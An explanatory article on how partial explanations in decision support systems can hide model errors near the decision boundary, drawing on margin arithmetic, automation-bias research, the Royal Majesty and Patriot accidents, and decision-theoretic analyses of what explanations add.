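# Partial explanations in decision support and the detection of model errors near the decision boundary

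## What a partial explanation is and why borderline cases matter

A decision support system is software that gives a person a recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to them. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, hospitals to read scans and estimate risks, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Many also display an explanation, such as a short list of factors that counted for or against the recommendation. The usual argument for showing one is that people who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

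Nearly all explanations of a model's recommendation are partial, meaning they leave out some of the factors or steps that produced it. A model may use hundreds of inputs, which is more than a person will read about. The omission seldom matters in a clear case, because the omitted part could not have changed the recommendation, but in a close case it can decide the recommendation, and the user may be unable to tell. How much an explanation helps depends on three things that people often confuse: whether the explanation matches the model, whether the model is right about the world, and whether the person acts well on both.

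### Scores, thresholds and margins

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, which turn the inputs for a case into a score and use a threshold to turn the score into a recommendation. In the simplest kind, the linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In logistic regression, a linear model common in lending and medicine, the score is the log-odds of an outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome occurs to the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, log-odds of +1 to about 0.73, and log-odds of −1 to about 0.27.

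The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one recommendation to another. A case's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. A wrong recommendation is a borderline error if the case's margin is small and a confident error if it is large. Whether a margin is small depends on the scale of the score and on how large the mistakes in the inputs could plausibly be.

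The model's boundary is distinct from the true dividing line, such as the line between applicants who would repay a loan and those who would not. Training data and design choices determine the model's boundary, but nobody can see the true line on the day of the decision. A recommendation is wrong when a case falls on one side of the model's boundary and on the other side of the true line.

Training several models on the same data shows how much a model's decision boundary depends on arbitrary details of how it was built. Models with nearly identical accuracy can give the same person opposite recommendations, which is known as predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun which found that predictions varied between models especially near decision boundaries, and that this variation disproportionately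 affected members of minority groups. If one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, one of them is wrong about that applicant, and their overall accuracy can't show which. A study of models that predict reoffending, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), concludes that the problem may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because the predictions of rival models can overlap heavily. It adds that where the models disagree, relative to the threshold, can support a policy such as resolving doubt in the subject's favour.

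Errors do not always gather at the boundary, however. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, trained logistic regression on ten public datasets and withheld each model's answer when the score fell inside a band around the boundary. Their heart disease data had 90 test cases, of which 38 fell inside the band. The model was right on 85.56% of all 90 cases and on 96.15% of the 52 outside the band, so 11 of its 13 errors were borderline. In the Pima Indians diabetes data, the band held only 3 of 231 cases, and leaving them out raised accuracy from 74.46% to 75.00%, so 57 of the 59 errors lay outside it. Part of the contrast comes from the width of the bands, which the procedure set separately for each dataset by weighing errors against withheld answers. Still, a method that helps only near the boundary would have helped the first model much more than the second, where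 it could have addressed only 2 errors.

### The explanations people see

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, are post-hoc, meaning they produce the explanation separately, after the model has given its output. SHAP assigns a number to every input, but people rarely see all the numbers. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) kept only the five inputs with the greatest weight when they tested SHAP in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, because they considered longer explanations harder to reason about. An explanation can therefore become partial at the last step, when it is displayed.

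For images, a partial explanation is a highlighted region. The highlighted pixels need not be the ones a person would choose. In an example from Fernandes and Rocha, a model had to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, and pixels outside the pen stroke could affect its decision.

A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. For example, the same applicant would have passed with less debt. Each counterfactual shows only one way to cross the decision boundary. Partly for this reason, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for assessing explanation methods, recommends letting users ask for the comparison that interests them. Other systems show similar past cases and leave the person to work out how they compare with the current one.

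Written reasons are the most familiar form of partial explanation, and US lending rules show that they can be partial by design. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender that rejects an application to disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender need not explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. These notices go to the applicant, but a loan officer who sees the top three or four factors is in much the same position.

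### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fail to match its model in two ways. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished them in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* using two terms from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, restates completeness as whether the explanation identifies all the underlying causes.

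Their study of a music recommender shows how a designer can vary soundness and completeness separately. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a branching set of rules about features such as tempo and energy. To lower soundness, the researchers explained the choice with a much simpler substitute, a tree that used a single feature. To lower completeness without lowering soundness, they displayed only 5 of the 15 listeners with similar taste whose habits had shaped the recommendations.

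Soundness and completeness are both aspects of faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. Soundness is especially at risk in post-hoc methods because they describe the model from outside, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* asks developers of these methods to measure the error the methods introduce. An explanation can be sound and complete even when the model is wrong.

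### A loan decision at the threshold

A hypothetical loan application shows what an accurate but incomplete explanation can hide. A lender's model estimates the log-odds that an applicant will default and flags anyone above 0, which is a probability above 0.50. It uses ten factors but displays only the three with the largest contributions.

| Part of the score | Contribution (log-odds) | On the screen? |
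|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.40 | No |
| Existing debts | +0.90 | Yes |
| Late payments | +0.70 | Yes |
| Years in present job | −0.60 | Yes |
| Seven other factors together | −0.52 | No |
| Total | +0.08 | As a probability of 0.52 |

The model flags the applicant. Income is one of the seven hidden factors, and it contributes +0.15 only because a clerk mistyped it. Without that contribution, the total is −0.07, the probability falls to 0.48, and the applicant passes. If the applicant would in fact repay, the flag is a borderline error that the loan officer would want to catch.

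The explanation gives the officer little help in finding the error. All three displayed numbers describe the model accurately, and the debts and late payments are real. An officer who knows the baseline can add it to the displayed factors, get +0.60, and work out that the hidden factors must sum to −0.52, so as a group they favour the applicant. But that total doesn't reveal that one of them wrongly counts against the applicant. If the screen had shown income, the officer could have checked it against a payslip. Income was left out because its contribution was small, and a contribution of that size can change the decision only when the margin is also small.

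If the same typing mistake occurs in an application with a total of +2.50, a probability of about 0.92, removing the mistaken +0.15 leaves +2.35, or about 0.91, and the model still flags the applicant. The explanation is no more complete than in the first case, but the omission is harmless because the total is far enough from the decision boundary.

### When the displayed part settles the recommendation

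The general condition follows from the same sums. Write s for the score, t for the threshold and m = s − t for the margin of a flagged case. Hold the baseline and the displayed factors where they are and let the hidden factors take other values. For each hidden factor j, let δⱼ be the largest amount by which its contribution could fall from its present level. The lowest score the case could then have is s minus the sum of the δⱼ, and the flag survives if that lowest score still exceeds t. Rearranged:

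sum of δⱼ over the hidden factors < m

The displayed factors determine the recommendation only if the hidden factors cannot outweigh the margin. If each of the lender's seven hidden factors could lower the score by at most 0.30, together they could lower it by at most 2.10. That is less than the margin of 2.50 in the clear case, so the three displayed factors determine the recommendation there, but it is far more than the margin of 0.08 in the borderline case, where they do not. For an applicant who passes, the same reasoning applies to how much the hidden factors could raise the score.

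Computer scientists have studied this condition as a definition of a good explanation. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, look for a minimal set of an instance's features that makes all the other features irrelevant to the decision. In their example of a college admissions model, a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average are enough for rejection, whatever else is in the file. For linear classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues find the smallest such set by sorting the factors by δ and fixing them from the largest down until the rest can no longer change the result. In their example, a classifier uses four radio stations to guess whether a listener is young or older. For one listener, the margin in favour of "young" is 2.56 and the values of δ are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0.00. With the first two stations fixed, the others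 can reduce the margin by at most 2.49, so two stations are enough, but if the margin were 2.40, the explanation would need a third.

Sets that meet the condition are often much longer than the explanations people see on a screen. For a spam filter with 57 features, Fernandes and Rocha needed an average of 28.2 features to guarantee the classification of an email outside the uncertain band. Anchors, a popular method that estimates by sampling and gives no such guarantee, returned an average of 1.24. Short explanations are sometimes enough. In breast cancer data with 30 features, an average of 1.69 guaranteed the classification of cases outside the band.

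The condition is strict because it assumes every hidden factor could take its worst value at once, even in combinations that never occur. A reviewer worried about one kind of mistake can use a milder test and check only whether a mistake of that size could exceed the margin. The simple sum also works only when the factors' contributions are additive. When factors interact, the definition of Shih, Choi and Darwiche still applies, but finding the set can be computationally infeasible.

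A recommendation can meet the condition and still be wrong. If the applicant at +2.50 would have repaid, the flag is a confident error, and correcting the typed income does not remove it. The cause must be something larger, such as a bad weight, a fact the model never received, or a gross mistake in a heavily weighted factor.

### Following and rejecting advice

Whatever the explanation contains, the person either follows or rejects the recommendation, which is either right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) set out the four resulting outcomes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

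| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

One route to overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers differ in how they count the outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person's initial answer, given before any advice, was right and the person switched after seeing wrong advice. This stricter count isolates the influence of the advice, so it excludes a loan officer who would have flagged the applicant anyway, whom the table counts as overrelying.

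In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by outcomes. The usual definition treats following wrong advice as the same mistake whether the person and the model were about equally likely to be right or one was much more likely than the other. The objection is strongest near the boundary. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies, about 48 of every 100 applicants given a 0.52 probability of default will repay. An officer with no better information will therefore often follow wrong advice without having reasoned badly. To account for this, Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss caused by following the model too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong cases.

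How often people agree with a model does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 applications. One officer rejects exactly the 10 wrong recommendations and makes 100 correct decisions. Another rejects 10 of the right recommendations, accepts all the wrong ones and makes 80 correct decisions. Both agreed with the model 90 times. A third officer accepts every recommendation without reading it, so he agrees 100 times and gets 90 decisions right, the same number as the model alone. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, does not count mere compliance with an accurate system as appropriate reliance, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) requires both relying on helpful advice and refusing unhelpful advice.

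*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how far the measures can diverge. In its experiment, participants received advice from an AI system that used more than one type of data and was right on 75% of trials. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, explanations in plain language, or both. The share of trials with appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. Across all conditions, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but the additions did not improve it. The additions made participants follow the AI more often, which by itself raises the share of appropriate reliance when the AI is usually right. A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have reached 75%, more than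 the average in any of the four groups.

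## What human factors research found about overtrust in automation

People had trouble telling right advice from wrong long before machine learning models came with explanations. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found this problem in cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges in the 1980s and 1990s. The aids they studied rarely gave reasons for their alarms or instructions, but operators could usually check these against other instruments. The loan officer has a harder task, because the evidence of a mistake may not be on the screen.

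### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the result. Misuse and disuse resemble overreliance and underreliance, but they describe an operator's habits over many occasions rather than single decisions.

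False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers set an alarm's threshold by balancing false alarms against missed events, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often ignore how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults, sounds on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong, and monitors a machine that has a fault in 1 check out of 1,000. In 100,000 checks, the alarm will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times falsely, so only 9% of alarms are real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right but will eventually miss a fault.

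Misuse and disuse are behaviours, while trust is an attitude that influences behaviour without fully determining it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. They call a good match "calibration", which here does not mean the calibration of probabilities.

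Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in a system's ability. If a model is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline cases, and four in five cases are clear, it is right on 88% of cases overall. A user who expects it to be right 88% of the time on every case judges its overall accuracy correctly, but their trust has poor resolution and is far too high near the decision boundary. Lee and See list three kinds of information that people can base trust on: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. An explanation of a single recommendation mainly provides information about how the system works.

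### Errors with and without an aid

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A loan officer can make the first error by turning down an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged, and the second by approving a risky applicant whom it failed to flag. The second error is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen prompts the officer to check.

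In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka measured how often people made these errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on its route. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the response to make. Skitka told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

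| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall because the aid was right on the other 88 events.

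The averages give a rough estimate of how often such an aid can fail before it stops helping. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.52 when it failed. If the students had treated a less reliable aid in the same way, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. A model with good overall accuracy can easily be wrong more often than that near its decision boundary. Fernandes and Rocha's heart disease model had an error rate of 29% there. But the one-in-five figure does not apply directly to borderline cases, because Skitka's students had perfect instruments to fall back on and would almost always have responded correctly without the aid. People judging borderline cases unaided make more mistakes, so wrong advice spoils fewer correct decisions.

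On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, while those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more. These are correlations among about 40 people, but they suggest that asking users how reliable they think a system is will not reveal whether they check it.

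### Attempts to reduce the errors

Professional pilots and doctors make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern airliners with computer displays through simulated flights with planned automation failures. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results. Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign that feeling, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to report it. Imposed accountability did help in a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and another colleague, where students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

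Skitka found that two crew members were no better than one at catching the automation's mistakes. The 144 students in the study flew the simulator either alone or in pairs. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but one had the controls while the other did multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other work. Across all the groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka notes that people often put in less effort in groups than alone, which could cancel the advantage of having a second person watching.

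The same experiment tested two ways of encouraging people to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants in training that they must verify. Training helped only when it described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Participants who received this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce errors of omission.

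Overtrust may arise partly because people stop looking for contrary evidence. Skitka tested this by giving people the conflicting evidence so that they didn't have to look for it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable both sources were. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Similar studies about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04, although students in both leaned towards whichever source recommended action, such as pulling over or shutting down the reactor.

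Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they read the gauges and dismissed them. The scenarios were imaginary and supplied reliability figures that operators seldom have, so other causes remain possible. Later experiments found that some people do look at a contradictory reading but discount it or fail to take it in. If failing to look is a large part of the problem, the choice of facts in an explanation matters. Showing the evidence against a recommendation saves the user from having to search for it, while a partial explanation that omits this evidence may make the search seem unnecessary.

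Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it too much. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, started from the finding that people often both misuse and disuse automated aids. In three experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and other colleagues had students use an automated detector to help them find a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students trusted the detector at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err, for example because the shading of a tree can resemble a person. Ideally, such an explanation would help people decide which photographs to examine more carefully, but it also increased their trust in the detector and their reliance on it, even when these were unwarranted.

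### Two accidents

Overreliance has also caused harm outside the laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes consequences of automation bias ranging from false legal accusations to death. Two accidents that led to official inquiries show how overreliance can cause harm, and they differ in how much the people involved could have known.

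In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a GPS antenna cable that had come loose soon after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day, and the ship was about 17 miles off course when it grounded.

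The officers had several chances to notice the error. The GPS receiver had sounded a brief alarm and displayed small letters to indicate that it was estimating. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge was giving the correct position, but the officers did not compare it with the GPS position. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate, but both were now calculated from speed and heading, so they agreed and no alarm sounded. One officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected one and assumed that it was the right buoy. Another failed to find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts then reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the planned route, but that officer did not change course. The board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, as well as poor training, the design of the bridge system and that officer's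 failure to act on the warning signs.

In March 2003, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado was not answering the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The crew also could not get information from the wider network because the battery was still waiting for communications equipment. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

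Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance and also found that operators had learned to trust its largely automatic software. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in view of some 60 batteries, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

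In both cases, people accepted a machine's mistaken output, but the remedies differ. The Royal Majesty's officers needed to use information they already had, while the Patriot crew needed more information or more time, so urging them to be vigilant would have done little. A person facing a model error near the decision boundary may be in either position, depending on whether the file contains the fact that would expose it.

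Accident reports like these show that trained professionals overrely on automation even when lives are at stake. They also reveal causes that laboratory studies leave out, such as missing equipment and military doctrine. But they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer noticed the fault in time. Investigators also know how events ended, which can make a neglected cue look more obvious than it was. Simulator studies avoid both problems because researchers plan the failures and count every opportunity for error. Researchers can also compare the same events with and without the aid to establish that it caused the errors. However, simulator studies are less realistic. Skitka's students had little at stake, and their aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, far more often than a ship's GPS does.

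### Cadets and AI advice

A recent military experiment offers some evidence on whether the older pattern holds for AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

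In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI advice in these rounds was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time, and cadets did so 8.3% of the time. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it.

Both figures are far below the 54% to 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, and differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Kahn and colleagues asked for an answer before they gave any advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Their participants also had a single task, whereas Skitka's had to keep steering. The AI in Kahn's study was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people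 make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence that people have become more careful.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust follows evidence of reliability. In this experiment, however, the tested advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets' preference for them, though sensible in general, could not help them tell right advice from wrong. The description also applied to the adviser as a whole, so it did not show which individual recommendations were doubtful.

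It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser, and a statistical adjustment based on five practice rounds may not fully remove this difference between the groups. The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

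Kahn and colleagues found no such advantage in algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. They illustrate its dangers with the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In the experiment, they counted aversion in 45.1% of the public's easier rounds with AI advice and 44.4% of the cadets'. These figures almost certainly overstate aversion. Only about half of the advice was right, so the figures would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The measure counts every failure to switch answers as a rejection, so it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

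The harder rounds came closest to a borderline case. In some of them, the image completely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants could not tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore left the harder rounds out of their error analysis, which means the cadets' lower error rate applies to mistakes that a careful person could have caught by looking at the image.

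## What an explanation can add for an ideal decision maker

When the picture hid part of the aircraft, the cadets could not have caught wrong advice however careful they were. Researchers can use decision theory to separate such mistakes from the ones a person could have caught. They calculate how well a perfectly rational person could do with the information available, and then how much better that person could do with an explanation as well. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that a rational person who already has the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from the explanation. Real people can still gain from one, but the proof narrows the possible ways this can happen.

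### The decision problem

The running example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know the state, which is whether the patient has the disease. The two possible actions are ordering the biopsy and not ordering it. A utility function gives each combination of action and state a number for how good it is.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
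| No biopsy | ε | ε |

The value of sparing the patient the procedure is ε, a number between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected utility of p, so the doctor should order one when p is greater than the decision threshold ε.

Whatever the doctor sees before deciding is a signal. Here the signals are the patient's data X, the model's prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. The ideal agent knows how often each combination of signals occurs with and without the disease. It uses this knowledge to work out the probability of disease for the patient at hand and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average utility is the rational benchmark. For a set of signals V, action a, state s and utility u, the benchmark is

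R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

Nobody who has only the same signals can do better on average than an ideal decision maker. The rational baseline, R(∅), is the score of an ideal agent who knows only how common the disease is and so must make the same decision for every patient. The value of the information is the difference between the ideal decision maker's score with the signals and this baseline.

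Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. Without further information, the best policy is to order no biopsies, which scores 0.5 per patient. Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. The doctor orders biopsies for the high-risk group, which scores 0.7, and none for the other group, which still scores 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.1 per patient. If the two groups had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, the scan would be worth nothing for this decision, because the doctor would order no biopsies in either group.

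### Proposition 1

An explanation method calculates Z from X and Ŷ. Proposition 1 of the paper states that adding Z to these signals leaves the benchmark unchanged:

R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

An ideal agent who receives the explanation can ignore it, so it cannot make the agent worse off. Without the explanation, the agent still has everything the method used to produce it and can work it out unaided. Any strategy that uses the explanation is therefore available in both cases, so the best possible score is the same. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reach the same result through a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.

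In Blackwell's theory, a garbling is a signal that someone could produce from another signal without knowing anything more about the state. A temperature rounded to the nearest ten degrees is a garbling of the exact reading. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is a garbling of the inputs and the prediction in this sense, though the word suggests distortion. Guo and colleagues made this point in a footnote to their 2024 framework for measuring reliance.

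The prediction is a garbling of the inputs, so an ideal agent who has all of the inputs doesn't need the model either. Real doctors and loan officers are far from this ideal, but one consequence applies to them too. If two applicants have identical files, the model gives them the same score and a deterministic explanation method gives them the same explanation, even if one will repay and the other will default. Methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, may produce slightly different explanations for identical files, but the differences are unrelated to who will repay.

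### What the proof assumes

Proposition 1 applies to someone who sees all the inputs. Many systems show their users less than the model received, so an explanation can give them new facts. For example, a loan officer who sees only the flag learns something about the applicant from a list of the three largest factors, and this can improve the decision.

The ideal agent also knows how often every combination of signals occurs with each outcome. A real person doesn't, so they could learn from a past case with a known outcome or from the model's error rate on similar files. Proposition 1 rules out a gain from such facts only because it assumes the agent already knows them.

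*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and asks what a person must know for an explanation to be useful. It proves that an explanation derived from the model alone can help people predict what the model will do. But if people already see the prediction, the explanation cannot help them judge the right answer, or whether the model is wrong, unless they have some intuition about the task. The paper gives the example of an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. An explanation that highlights "basketball" shows the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but the alien cannot tell whether that association is correct.

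A person who knows the language can check whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because the defendant is well educated, most people will suspect an error. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with predictions more often when the researchers removed the cues their intuition could use, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions.

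Intuition can be wrong, though. Chen and colleagues use the word "Chicago" as an example of something a model should not need to detect fake hotel reviews, but they later point out that it was a useful sign in one dataset, because the paid writers of fake reviews of Chicago hotels tended to leave out more specific details, such as the street. A decision maker who rejected the model's advice because it relied on "Chicago" would have rejected good advice.

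The theorem also assumes that people see the best prediction the model can make. A screen that shows only "flag" or "pass" hides the probability behind it. With an attribution list that includes all the numbers, a loan officer could add up the score and see that the case is close to the threshold. The officer would not know which way the case should go, but would know that the model was unsure. Showing the probability would give the same information more directly.

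### How real people can gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three ways people fall short of the ideal. A misinformed person takes in the inputs only imprecisely, like a doctor who has a minute to read a long record. An explanation can help by highlighting the parts that matter, provided it takes less effort to use than the record. A misoptimising person has the right beliefs but chooses inconsistently, perhaps from haste. An explanation can help this person judge whether to follow the model's prediction. An uninformed person knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth. Like the alien, this person can benefit only if the explanation contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

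The same paper reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most affected a model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so an ideal agent would have gained nothing from them. But they may have made people read more closely or follow the model more readily. So when people are more accurate with an explanation, that is weak evidence that they learned anything from its content.

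In a second experiment, run by Bansal and other researchers, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the reanalysis, this was predictable because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own answers didn't already reflect.

### The size of the possible gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated the possible gain in a medical setting using a hospital database of chest X-rays and patient records. They inferred the disease, cardiac dysfunction, from blood tests and set ε to 0.5 for illustration. An ideal agent with the patient's data scored about 0.12 more than one who knew only how common the condition was, a gain of roughly 25% of the baseline.

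The 0.12 is a ceiling for the decision as a whole, whatever the explanation method. It includes what a doctor already gains from reading the X-ray or following the prediction, so an explanation could add at most the part the doctor is still missing. The estimate is also rough because it depends partly on how the researchers grouped similar images. They grouped them because no two X-rays are identical, so an agent that learned from each image separately would appear to be perfect.

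They then measured how much an ideal agent would gain from an explanation without the patient's data. They compared LIME and SHAP attributions with two kinds of similar case, those where the model made the same prediction and those where it made the opposite one. The similar cases helped more than the attributions, perhaps because a similar case shares some of the patient's features, while an attribution mainly describes how the model used them. All four helped much less than the data, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would miss most of what could improve the decision.

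This ranking may not match how useful the explanations are when combined with other information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, equivalent to guessing whether two coins landed on different sides. Seeing one coin helps only if the other is seen too, and then the answer is certain. Similarly, a warning that a model is unreliable reveals almost nothing about a patient's disease, but it could lead a doctor to rely on a better source.

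### Errors that no explanation can reveal

Even an ideal agent makes mistakes, and a calibrated model's probabilities show how many to expect. Suppose such a model flags 1,000 loan applicants as more likely than not to default.

| Probability of default | Applicants | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Borderline cases make up a tenth of the total but contain 48 of the 93 errors. A reviewer who has time for only 100 files will therefore come across many more errors by choosing borderline ones.

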